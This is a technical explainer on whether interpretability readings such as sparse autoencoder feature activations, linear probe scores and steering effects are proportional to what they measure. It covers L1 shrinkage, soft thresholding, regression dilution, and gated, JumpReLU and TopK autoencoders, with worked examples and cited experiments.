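# Linearity, shrinkage and saturation in feature activations, probe scores and steering

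## What would it mean for an interpretability reading to be proportional?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its tools give numbers for how strongly a feature fires on a sentence, how high a classifier scores the sentence, and how much the model's behaviour changes when a researcher alters its internal state. People often assume these numbers are proportional to what they measure, so that a reading of 6 means twice as much as a reading of 3. To test that assumption, we need to describe the tools, define a few terms from the science of measurement, and compare the numbers with something independent.

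### Activations and directions

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of often several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. The residual stream after layer 20 is therefore the token's initial vector plus the outputs of the first 20 layers.

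Many researchers suppose that concepts correspond to directions in this space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), broke it into two requirements. "Composition as Addition" means that features that occur together contribute the sum of their vectors. "Intensity as Scaling" means that a feature that is present more strongly contributes a longer vector in the same direction. The idea of an amount depends on the scaling requirement. Olah left open whether to also require that a linear function can recover the intensity, up to some noise. This condition is separate because a model might store an amount faithfully in a form that a particular tool reads badly.

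Practical work often assumes that the size of a score scales with strength. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) prompts its automated interpretability agent to read the sign of a concept score as the side the activation leans towards and the magnitude as "how strongly" it leans.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes the same idea, but only for features that have a natural order, such as size or sentiment. Moving along a direction should scale those features, but the paper says the magnitude may mean something else for languages or animals. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also warns against always treating the magnitude as the amount of a property in the input.

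### Three instruments

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rebuilds an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ h₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here h₀ is a constant vector and each d is a direction of length one. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and its coefficient f, which is never negative, is its feature activation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, in which the SAE computes f as a weighted sum of the entries of h and sets any negative result to zero. A training penalty keeps most coefficients at zero. The usual choice is the L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients and so also makes the nonzero ones too small, an error known as shrinkage.

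A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The weights w define a direction, b is a constant, and the sum w·h + b is the logit, which has no upper or lower bound. The sigmoid function σ converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. "Probe score" can mean either number, and the choice matters because the two are not proportional. Logits of 2, 4 and 8 become probabilities of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of probe with difference-in-means, a simpler method that subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones.

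A steering vector is a direction v that researchers add to the activation while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, call the multiplier α the steering strength and build v by difference-in-means. On its own, α says little about the size of the push, which also depends on the length of v and on the length of the activation it lands on. Relative steering strength takes both into account:

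relative strength = |α| × length of v ÷ length of h

Steering with a vector of length 5 and a coefficient α of 4 adds a vector of length 20 to the activation. That is 20% of the length of an activation of length 100, but 5% of one of length 400. Unlike in an ordinary measurement, the researcher already knows the size of the added vector exactly, and the reading is the resulting change in behaviour.

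### Gain, offset, threshold and saturation

Let a be the true amount and r the reading. The reading is proportional if r = ka, so that doubling the amount doubles the reading. It is linear if r = ka + c, a straight line that need not pass through zero. It is monotonic if a larger amount always gives a larger reading, even if the increases are uneven. The constant k is the gain and c is the offset. Chemists call the gain sensitivity, which IUPAC defines under *sensitivity of a measuring system* as the change in the indication divided by the change in the quantity. The gain can differ from one part of the scale to another. The reading stays at zero below a threshold, and it is saturated when the gain has fallen so far that further increases in the amount barely change it.

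The table shows how five true amounts would read under each kind of error.

| Reading | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Reading at 3 ÷ reading at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gain of one half | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Offset of +0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Offset of −0.5, floor at zero | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
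| Saturation, r = 2a/(1 + a) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A wrong gain preserves ratios if it is the same everywhere. But if two features have different gains, comparing their readings is misleading even when each is perfectly proportional. The negative offset preserves differences between the larger amounts but distorts their ratios, so 3 looks like five times 1.

A high correlation does not show that a reading is proportional. The saturating row correlates with the true amounts at 0.97, and the row with the negative offset at more than 0.99. Analytical chemists use stricter checks. For drug testing, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) recommends testing at least five concentrations spread across the range and reporting the slope and intercept as well as the correlation. It also recommends looking for patterns in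 the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line. In the saturating row, a fitted straight line is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, which shows that the relationship is curved.

A curved response can still give a proportional result. The European Medicines Agency accepts a non-linear calibration for biological assays with S-shaped curves, provided that its results are proportional to the true values. In the saturating row, the formula a = r/(2 − r) converts the reading r back to the exact amount a, so a reading of 1.5 gives 3. But the correction cannot remove noise. An error of 0.05 in the reading shifts the estimate by about 0.1 when the true amount is 1, and by about 0.4 when it is 3. Close to the ceiling, the amount becomes practically impossible to recover.

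A reading therefore needs a working range, which *Planning and Reporting Method Validation Studies* (Barwick, 2025) describes as the interval over which a method gives results with acceptable uncertainty. For interpretability readings, it helps to state both the claimed relation and the tolerated error. If the claim is that the uncorrected saturating reading equals the true amount to within 10%, its working range is only about 0.82 to 1.22. A claim that the reading preserves order would hold over the whole table.

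### What to check a reading against

These terms all assume that there is a true amount. Barwick lists three sources of a reference value for finding a method's bias: a certified material, a sample to which the chemist has added a known quantity, and a different method. No laboratory can supply a text certified to contain a known amount of deception. Interpretability researchers instead use four substitutes, each of which corresponds to a different measurand, meaning the quantity one intends to measure (JCGM 2012).

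A researcher can test proportionality with **amounts planted in synthetic data**, by constructing activations from known directions in known amounts and checking what the instrument returns. In a minimal example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, an SAE with a single feature returns one half when the true value is 1 and the penalty weight is 1. Karlekar and colleagues use semi-synthetic data with known concept structure to check whether their method recovers the parts of a direction. Planted amounts isolate the instrument's response curve, but real activations may not have the structure the researcher built in. For a linear probe with weights w, the test can be uninformative, because adding an amount a of direction d to an activation must change the logit by a(w·d).

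The projection of an activation on a unit direction is the activation's length times the cosine of the angle between the two. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked the projection on a word's direction while models wrote something else, under instructions such as to think about the word at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4. In later layers, the cosine stayed above its baseline even when the models were told not to think about the word, but the activations' relative length dropped and brought the projection back towards its baseline. Other features can also change a projection. For example, a feature at strength 20 whose direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the chosen direction adds 2 to the reading. Comparing an SAE or a probe with a projection therefore shows only whether the two methods agree. Barwick makes the same point about chemistry,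 where the alternative method may itself be biased.

A reading could be proportional to a graded property of the input. Some properties are exact, such as a number or date in the text, but vaguer concepts need ratings. Anthropic had versions of its model Claude rate the relevance of a concept to short passages from 0 to 10. Rank correlations between the versions were high, although Claude 3 Haiku gave more all-or-nothing scores. Rank correlation tests only agreement about order, so it cannot show that an 8 means twice the relevance of a 4. Even when the property is exact, the model may not store it linearly. If the model stores the logarithm of a number, an instrument that is proportional to the stored value will give a flattening curve when plotted against the number itself, and the instrument will seem to be at fault. Planting known amounts of a feature in the activations can help separate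 the model's encoding from the instrument's response.

**A change in output.** The researcher alters the activation and measures what the model then writes or predicts. Of the four references, only this one can show that a direction affects behaviour. However, the later layers also affect the result, and the shape of the curve depends on the scale used to measure the output. Karlekar and colleagues compare the likelihoods of two opposing continuations and report the result as a ratio. If each unit of dose lowers the natural logarithm of such a ratio by 1, a ratio that starts at 1 falls along a curve, to 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, while its logarithm falls in a straight line. A larger dose may not even produce a larger effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simplified transformer, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α grows.

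### Uses that need order and uses that need spacing

The draft fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) keeps a separate class for ordinal quantities, which can be put in order but whose differences and ratios are undefined. One of its examples is Rockwell hardness. Order is enough for plenty of interpretability work, such as finding the passages on which a feature fires most strongly. It is also enough for raising an alarm when a probe score passes a cut-off, since applying the same strictly increasing transformation to the scores and the cut-off leaves the same passages above it. But the order has to hold across the contexts in which the monitor runs. If the offset changes between two kinds of prompt, a mild case from one can score higher than a serious case from the other.

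Comparing averages requires a reading that preserves the spacing between amounts as well as their order. For example, if one pair of texts has true amounts 0.4 and 3 and another has 1 and 2, the first pair has the higher true mean, 1.7 against 1.5. Under the saturating curve in the table, the means become 1.04 and 1.17, which reverses the ranking of the pairs even though the individual texts are still in the right order. Statements about differences need a linear reading, and statements such as "twice as strong" need a proportional one. Adding the separate effects of two steering vectors requires more than proportionality, because each could have a proportional effect alone and interfere with the other when a researcher applies both.

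Extrapolating from one dose is the use most vulnerable to departures from proportionality. A single measurement determines the slope only if the response is a straight line through zero. If a steering strength of 1 raises some behaviour by 10 percentage points, a proportional response would be 30 points at a strength of 3, while the saturating curve gives 15. Measuring a second dose would let the researcher account for an offset, but detecting a bend requires at least three doses.

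## Why does an L1 penalty make sparse autoencoders understate feature strength?

An SAE learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows with its errors. For an activation h and the reconstruction ĥ, the standard loss is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Anthropic describes the same two terms for its own SAEs in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

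Gradient descent needs a penalty that changes gradually. The number of active latents measures sparsity more directly, but it changes in jumps, so an L1 penalty uses the sum of the feature activations instead. That sum falls when a latent switches off, but it also falls when an active latent shrinks, which doesn't make the activations sparser.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the L1 penalty needs a constraint on the length of each direction. Without one, an SAE could halve every feature activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. When each direction's length is fixed at one, an SAE can lower the penalty on its active latents only by changing the reconstruction, usually by making it too small.

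### The optimum for a single feature

Suppose an activation contains one feature with true strength g, along a direction that the SAE has learned exactly. Let a now stand for the feature activation that the SAE assigns. The loss is then

(g − a)² + λa

Its slope with respect to a is −2(g − a) + λ, which is zero at a = g − λ/2. If g is smaller than λ/2, this value is negative, which an SAE does not allow. The loss then rises steadily from a = 0 upwards, so zero is the best choice. Together, the two cases give

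a = max(0, g − λ/2)

The shortfall is the same for weak and strong features. Raising a by a small step always adds λ times the step to the penalty. It also reduces the squared error by about 2(g − a) times the step, which depends only on the gap between a and the true strength g. The two effects balance when the gap is λ/2, whether g is 1 or 100.

With λ = 1, true strengths of 0.4, 1 and 3 give readings of 0, 0.5 and 2.5, which matches the offset of −0.5 with a floor at zero in the previous section's table. For the feature of strength 1, an accurate reading would give a loss of 1, all from the penalty. The reading of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.75, with 0.25 from the error and 0.5 from the penalty.

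No single scale factor can undo the offset. The best-fitting multiplier for these three readings, about 1.23, turns 0.5 and 2.5 into 0.62 and 3.08, which still differ by a factor of five instead of three. Adding 0.5 to each nonzero reading would restore 1 and 3 exactly, but it would not recover the weak feature, since a reading of zero could come from any true strength from 0 to 0.5.

A standard SAE encoder can produce this curve exactly by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction, subtracting λ/2 and setting negative results to zero. But if a feature always has strength 1 when it is present, the SAE could reach the same reading of 0.5 by halving its weights. We can distinguish an offset from a wrong gain only if the feature occurs at several strengths.

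### The lasso and soft thresholding

This curve also appears in the lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which Tibshirani (1996) proposed in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. The lasso fits a linear regression while limiting the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. When the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, it moves each ordinary least-squares coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. Tibshirani noted that this has the same form as the soft thresholding that David Donoho and Iain Johnstone had applied to wavelet coefficients, which describe a signal at different positions and scales.

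He contrasted it with ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients and multiplies every coefficient by the same constant factor. A third option is to add a fixed penalty for each nonzero coefficient, whatever its size. The table shows how all three affect the strengths used above.

| Added to the squared error | Reading | g = 0.4 | g = 1 | g = 3 | Reading at 3 ÷ reading at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
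| Nothing | g | 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Squared penalty, a² | g/2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| L1 penalty, a | max(0, g − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Fixed charge of 0.25 if a > 0 | g if above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The squared penalty preserves the ratios between feature activations but never reduces any of them to zero. A fixed penalty for each active feature sets weak features to zero and leaves the rest at full strength, as SAE researchers would like. But it reintroduces jumps, because a feature's activation goes straight from zero to full strength when it crosses the threshold.

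Tibshirani explained that shrinkage can help in regression, because accepting a little bias can make a model's predictions less variable and more accurate overall. One of his examples used eight predictors of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker, in men with prostate cancer. The lasso kept three of them, the same three as a method that searches for the best subset. But the lasso's coefficients were smaller than those of the full regression, while the subset method's tended to be larger. This difference in size is what matters to someone who reads the strength of a concept from an SAE.

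### Overlapping features

The offset of λ/2 holds for features at right angles to each other. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, so its directions must overlap. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* gives a formula for the general case: the 2017 paper writes the lasso solution as a least-squares fit on the selected predictors with an extra shrinkage term. For the SAE loss above, and an activation that consists only of the active features, the formula becomes

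a = g − (λ/2) G⁻¹1

Here a is the list of readings, g is the list of true strengths, G is the matrix of cosines between the active directions, and 1 is a list of ones. For two active features with a cosine of ρ, each reading is too low by (λ/2)/(1 + ρ). With λ = 1, a feature's reading is too low by 0.5 when the feature is active alone, by 0.33 when it is active with a feature at a cosine of 0.5, and by 1 when it is active with a feature at a cosine of −0.5. The same feature at the same strength can therefore give different readings in different sentences.

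An L1 penalty tends to understate feature strength, but it can overstate some latents on some inputs. Take three features of strength 3, where the first has a cosine of 0.6 with each of the others and those two are at right angles. With λ = 1, the first gets a coefficient of 3.36 and the others get 2.29. Raising the first coefficient helps to reconstruct all three features, so it can partly replace the other two and lower the total penalty. Tibshirani found something similar in regression, where a lasso coefficient can even have the opposite sign to the least-squares one if there are more than two correlated predictors.

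The cut-off causes a different problem when a concept spreads over many directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analysed a simplified activation with two parts. One is a stable cue, such as the word "wait" in a reasoning text, along a single direction. The other is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 further directions, which represents the many ways of writing the same reasoning. If b is the typical length of the variable part, the expected squared length that survives is at most

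b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

For example, with λ = 0.5, a cue of strength 1 is measured as 0.75. If the variable part also has a typical length of 1, at most 48% of its squared length remains when it covers 16 directions, and at most 1.4% when it covers 100, because each direction's share is then too small to pass the cut-off. The L1 penalty can therefore nearly erase a large component spread over many directions while reducing a compact one by only a quarter. The theorem assumes a perfect dictionary whose directions are at right angles and an ideal choice of coefficients, and Ma and colleagues present it as a motivation for their experiments.

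Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat SAE training as an attempt to learn to compute the lasso's solution in a single pass. The lasso reliably selects the right predictors only if the inactive ones are not too correlated with the active ones, and they argue that language model dictionaries necessarily violate this condition. They also note that a latent whose input to the cut-off is negative on every example receives no gradient, so training cannot reactivate it.

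Their remedy gives each latent its own penalty weight w, which is small for latents with a high average activation. They also add a squared penalty with weight λ₂ to make the solution more stable. Because their loss halves the squared error, the one-feature optimum becomes

a = max(0, (g − λw)/(1 + 2λ₂))

A small w nearly removes the offset, but the squared penalty introduces a gain below one. The average also depends on how often a feature fires as well as how strongly, so a feature that fires at 10 on 1% of tokens gets the same w as one that fires at 1 on 10% of tokens. A strong feature that is rare enough can therefore get a larger offset than a weak one that fires constantly.

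### Shrinkage in Pythia-70m

Wright and Sharkey (2024) first described the problem in SAEs, in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, and called it feature suppression. Their loss divides the squared error by d, the number of dimensions in the activation, and weights the penalty by c, so the one-feature optimum is g − cd/2. The same penalty weight can produce different offsets under different losses, so weights from different papers are not directly comparable.

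They trained one SAE on the residual stream after each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. Each SAE had 2,048 latents and trained for six passes over 100 million tokens of web text. The penalty weight was 0.002, so the formula predicts an offset of 0.002 × 512/2, or about 0.51.

They checked for shrinkage by dividing the length of each reconstruction by the length of the original activation. The average ratio was below 0.9 in the first five layers. They tried to repair the SAEs by multiplying each latent's activation by its own adjustable factor and training further without the penalty. They kept the encoder frozen because every version that retrained it made many more latents active. The table shows results for the most successful version, which also adjusted the decoder's directions and constant vector. Perplexity measures how badly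 the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its own activation, so lower is better.

| Layer | Active latents per token | Length ratio before repair | Length ratio after repair | Perplexity before repair | Perplexity after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 93.8 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 39 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 85.1 | 75.7 |
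| 5 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| 6 | 81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 73.2 | 61.3 |

On average, the repair reduced the squared error by about 9% and closed 24% of the gap in perplexity between the SAE's reconstruction and the original activation. Adjusting only the scale factors reduced the error by 6% and closed 16% of the gap. Training the original SAEs for longer, with the penalty still in place, changed almost nothing.

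Scale factors therefore account for about two thirds of the benefit, even though the theory predicts an offset. A factor can be right for a latent's typical strength but wrong for its weak and strong activations. If a latent's true strengths are 1 and 3 and its readings are 0.5 and 2.5, no single factor corrects both. The directions also changed slightly, with an average cosine of 0.983 between the old and new versions, so the penalty seems to have distorted some of the dictionary as well as the coefficients.

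### Strength, frequency and regression dilution

Under the one-feature formula, latents for weaker features should need larger scale factors to correct them, because a constant offset removes a larger fraction of a weak feature than of a strong one. How often a feature occurs should not matter, because its frequency cancels out of the calculation.

Wright and Sharkey tested both predictions on layer 5. The learned scale factor had a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of activation strength, as the formula predicts, but it also had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of frequency, where the formula predicts none. Because strength and frequency are related, Wright and Sharkey also calculated the scale factor's correlation with each while holding the other constant. Both partial correlations remained, at −0.50 for strength and 0.65 for frequency.

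They also looked at how much the repair added to each latent's average activation. If the offset is constant, this amount should be unrelated to strength. The simple correlation was close to zero, at −0.08, but it rose to 0.38 with frequency held constant. Frequency again had a clear effect, with a partial correlation of 0.65. A constant offset therefore only roughly describes a real SAE. This may be because the formula ignores the overlap between features, but the experiment did not test that.

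Frequency could also matter through regression dilution, a separate error that Wright and Sharkey distinguish from shrinkage. It occurs when a researcher fits a line using a noisy measurement of the predictor. In epidemiology, for instance, a single blood pressure reading is a noisy measure of a patient's usual blood pressure, so the fitted relationship between blood pressure and disease comes out too flat. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the size of the error when the noise is random and independent of the true value:

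fitted slope = true slope × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of noise)

In an SAE, the noise comes from other features whose directions overlap with the latent's encoder weights. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it occurs and the noise has a variance of 0.01. If the feature occurs on 10% of tokens, its variance is 0.09, and the best linear estimate has a slope of 0.9. If it occurs on 1% of tokens, its variance is about 0.01 and the slope falls to about 0.5. The estimate for a rare feature is lower because interference makes up more of what the encoder picks up. A cut-off can filter out some of this noise, so the numbers would differ in an SAE.

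Regression dilution would occur even without the L1 penalty (λ = 0). It also changes the gain, whereas the penalty subtracts an offset. Wright and Sharkey argue that their repair cannot fix it because the noise enters through the encoder, which they froze. A second reason is that the repair minimizes squared error, and the diluted estimate of a noisy signal has the smallest squared error.

Dilution also cannot explain the effect of frequency in Wright and Sharkey's data, because it affects rare features most, but the repair made its largest corrections to frequent ones. They concluded that suppression was worst for features with frequent but weak activations and did not explain why frequency mattered.

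### Measuring shrinkage from lengths

The ratio of the reconstruction's length to the activation's is easy to compute, but it exaggerates shrinkage when the reconstruction points in a slightly wrong direction. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the SAE's reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it. The closest reconstruction along that direction has length 9, so the ratio is 0.9 even when the reconstruction has the best possible length.

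The original readings in Pythia-70m must have been too small overall, because even the version of the repair that adjusted only the scale factors, while minimizing squared error, made the reconstructions longer. The ratio of 0.87 would not establish this by itself, since errors of direction alone could produce it. A ratio near 1 does not show that an SAE is accurate either. Layer 6 had a ratio of 0.995 before the repair, but its squared error still fell by 12%.

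Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that allows for errors of direction. They ask which single multiplier would bring the reconstructions closest to the activations, and define the relative reconstruction bias γ as one divided by that multiplier. Setting the slope of the squared error to zero gives

γ = mean of ‖ĥ‖² ÷ mean of (ĥ · h)

A γ of 1 means that rescaling would not help, and a γ below 1 indicates shrinkage. In the example, the reconstruction of length 9 gives 81 ÷ (9 × 10 × 0.9), which is 1. If the SAE shortened it to 8, the ratio of lengths would be 0.8 and γ would be 64 ÷ 72, or 0.89.

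When an SAE is unbiased (γ = 1), the formula implies that the mean squared length of its reconstructions equals that of the activations minus the mean squared error (in the example, 81 = 100 − 19). An unbiased SAE with any reconstruction error therefore has reconstructions with a smaller mean squared length than its inputs.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured γ for SAEs trained on the neuron activations of a one-layer language model. For standard SAEs, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ increased, which fits an offset of λ/2. For their gated SAEs, which apply the penalty only to the choice of active latents, γ was close to 1. They found the same pattern in Pythia-2.8B, a much larger model.

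But γ is one number for a whole SAE, and strong features dominate it because it averages squared lengths. Suppose two features at right angles have true strengths of 1 and 3, and the SAE gives them activations of 0.5 and 2.5. Then γ is 0.81, although the weaker feature is at 50% of its true strength and the stronger one at 83%. Errors can also cancel, so if the activations were 0.5 and 3.08, γ would be 1. A value near 1 rules out an overall scale error in the reconstruction, but it does not show that individual feature activations are correct.

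### The refinement test

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) ran a more detailed test on the feature activations themselves in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They ran an SAE on a set of model activations and recorded which latents were active. They then kept that selection and the decoder fixed and searched for the non-negative values of the active latents that minimized squared error. If the original values were systematically too small, this refinement should raise them on average.

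In the one-feature example, refinement changes 0.5 to 1 and 2.5 to 3. It adjusts each value separately, so it can correct an offset, which a scale factor cannot do. The feature of strength 0.4 stays at zero because the SAE did not select it. Gao and colleagues trace the method to earlier work, including the relaxed lasso, which uses the lasso to choose predictors and then partly or fully removes the shrinkage from their coefficients.

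Gao and colleagues compared standard SAEs with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents and need no penalty. Refinement tended to raise the feature activations of the standard SAEs. In the TopK SAEs, activations changed less and rose about as much as they fell. Refinement reduced squared error and improved the language model's predictions for both kinds of SAE, but it closed only part of the gap between them. The rest of the gap must come from something other than the sizes of the active latents, such as which latents the standard SAEs select or the directions they have learned.

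Whether refinement raises or lowers the activations is better evidence of shrinkage than the drop in error, because refinement minimizes error with the given latents and so will usually improve even an SAE with no bias. Refinement can also overcorrect. Suppose the cut-off has removed a feature of strength 0.4 whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with an active latent. Refinement will add 0.12 to that latent to make up for part of the missing feature. The refined value gives the best reconstruction, but it may differ from the true strength of the latent's own feature.

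### A 2026 audit on synthetic data

In July 2026, an independent researcher repeated the test on a small synthetic model trained to compress 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions (Bal 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*). Each feature was absent 95% of the time and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The model represented 22 features well and dropped the other 10. The features it kept tended to be those that counted most in its training.

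Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and compared an L1 version with a TopK version at similar sparsity. The table shows the effect of refinement on 5,000 activations held out from training.

| SAE | Active latents per input | Reduction in squared error | Average change in active values |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

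Refinement removed 91% of the L1 model's reconstruction error by raising its active values by more than a fifth on average. It also reduced the TopK model's error by 65%, but that model's values had no overall tendency to rise, so a drop in error alone is not enough to establish that a model understates feature strength.

In Bal's synthetic setting, the sizes of the active latents seem to explain nearly all of the L1 models' disadvantage in reconstruction, but they explained only part of it in the language models that Gao and colleagues studied. Before refinement, the L1 models in Bal's main comparison had an average error of 0.0143, against 0.0106 for the TopK models. If the percentages in the table applied to those averages, refinement would leave the L1 models with the lower error, at about 0.0013 against 0.0037.

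Bal's refinement test measured how well the SAEs reconstructed the compressed activations, not how closely their readings matched the strengths of the planted features. With 32 features that are each present 5% of the time, an average input contains 1.6 features, yet both SAEs used about four latents per input, so at least some of those latents must have represented something other than one whole feature. On average, the L1 models also had a closely aligned latent for only 77% of the 22 well-represented features. The 22.5% increase is good evidence that the penalty made the active values too small for reconstruction, but it does not directly measure how far the SAE understated the true feature strengths. Bal warns that the exact numbers apply to a small, easy case and should not be taken as estimates for real language models.

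Bal used the planted features to check whether latents fired when they should, and found an error that refinement cannot detect. In the better of two TopK SAEs, all 22 well-represented features had a latent with a closely matching direction, but two of those latents never fired when their feature was present. In both cases, the network had stored two features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for the pair. Because its activation cannot be negative, the latent responded to one feature and stayed at zero for the other, however strong that feature was. Refinement leaves such a latent at zero because it adjusts only the latents that the SAE has already selected.

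The paper's headline figure for these silent latents is up to 77%, but that is 17 of 22 features in a deliberately poor SAE, and most of the 17 had no latent with a closely matching direction. When Bal retrained that SAE with a more reproducible procedure, 18 features had a close match, and 3 of the matching latents never fired. Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using hand-written prompts for 83 concepts. Even with a looser standard for a match, only 7 concepts had a matching latent, and 1 of those 7 latents never fired on the prompts for its concept.

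## How do gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders remove the bias, and what do they leave?

An SAE's encoder detects which features are present and estimates how strong they are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Three designs that researchers applied to language models in 2024 follow from this. Gated SAEs apply the L1 penalty to a separate detector, JumpReLU SAEs add a fixed penalty for each active latent, and TopK SAEs set the number of active latents in advance, so they need no penalty.

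### Separating the cut-off from the scale

A standard encoder computes a weighted sum for each latent, the pre-activation z, and passes it through the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The encoder can raise the cut-off only by subtracting a constant from z, which also lowers every activation that remains above it.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple example, which they offer as an intuition and did not test on real activations. When a feature is present, z varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is absent, z varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, because other features overlap with the latent's weights. With a cut-off of 0, the latent fires on half of the inputs that lack the feature. A cut-off of 1 reduces this to 16%, but with ReLU the reading is then z − 1, so a z of 2 gives a reading of 1. Doubling the readings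 corrects that value, but a z of 1.5 then gives 1 and a z of 2.5 gives 3.

The remedy is a function that returns zero below the cut-off and z itself above it. Statisticians call this hard thresholding, whereas the L1 penalty produces soft thresholding. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives ReLU SAEs from an L1 penalty, and JumpReLU and TopK SAEs from an L0 penalty, which depends only on how many latents are active.

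Under an L0 penalty, leaving out a single feature of strength g adds g² to the squared error, while including it adds a fixed penalty c, so including it lowers the total loss only if g is above √c. With c = 0.25, the cut-off is 0.5, the same as under an L1 penalty with λ = 1.

| Penalty | g = 0.4 | g = 0.6 | g = 1 | g = 3 | Reading at 3 ÷ reading at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
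| L0, cost 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Both penalties remove the feature of strength 0.4. Above the cut-off, the L0 readings are exactly proportional to the true strengths. The L1 readings lose the largest share of the true strength just above the cut-off, where a feature keeps only a sixth of it. A feature five times as strong as that one therefore appears 25 times as strong.

### The Gated SAE

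A Gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent from the same weights w:

gate = w·(h − h₀) + b_gate

magnitude = s × w·(h − h₀) + b_mag

The feature activation is the magnitude if both numbers are positive, and zero otherwise. Each latent has its own scale s and its own two constants. Using separate weights for the two paths would make the SAE about 50% larger, while sharing them adds only two parameters per latent. Sharing also worked slightly better in tests on a one-layer language model. It makes the two paths equivalent to a single path with a hard threshold at b_mag − s × b_gate.

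Training is harder because the gate is a step that is either open or closed. A small change to b_gate usually leaves it in the same state, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for adjusting it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a loss with three terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the positive gate values) + ‖h − ĥ_gate‖²

The first term is the usual reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the gate values. In the third, the auxiliary term, ĥ_gate is another reconstruction that uses the positive gate values in place of the feature activations. Without the auxiliary term, the penalty would push b_gate down and nothing would push it back up. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, removed this term from a related design. About two latents then fired per token regardless of the penalty weight, and 98% of the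 latents never fired.

The penalty and the auxiliary term together have the same form as the standard SAE loss, so the gate values shrink. In the one-feature example with λ = 1, the gate value settles at g − 0.5 for any g above 0.5. But the SAE uses this value only to open the gate. The magnitude path learns from the first term alone and outputs the full strength g, so the readings match the L0 row of the table.

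The auxiliary reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its errors cannot change the feature directions. If they could, the dictionary would adapt to the shrunken gate values. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the decoder, performance fell. The two paths are still not fully separate, because the penalty affects the encoder weights they share.

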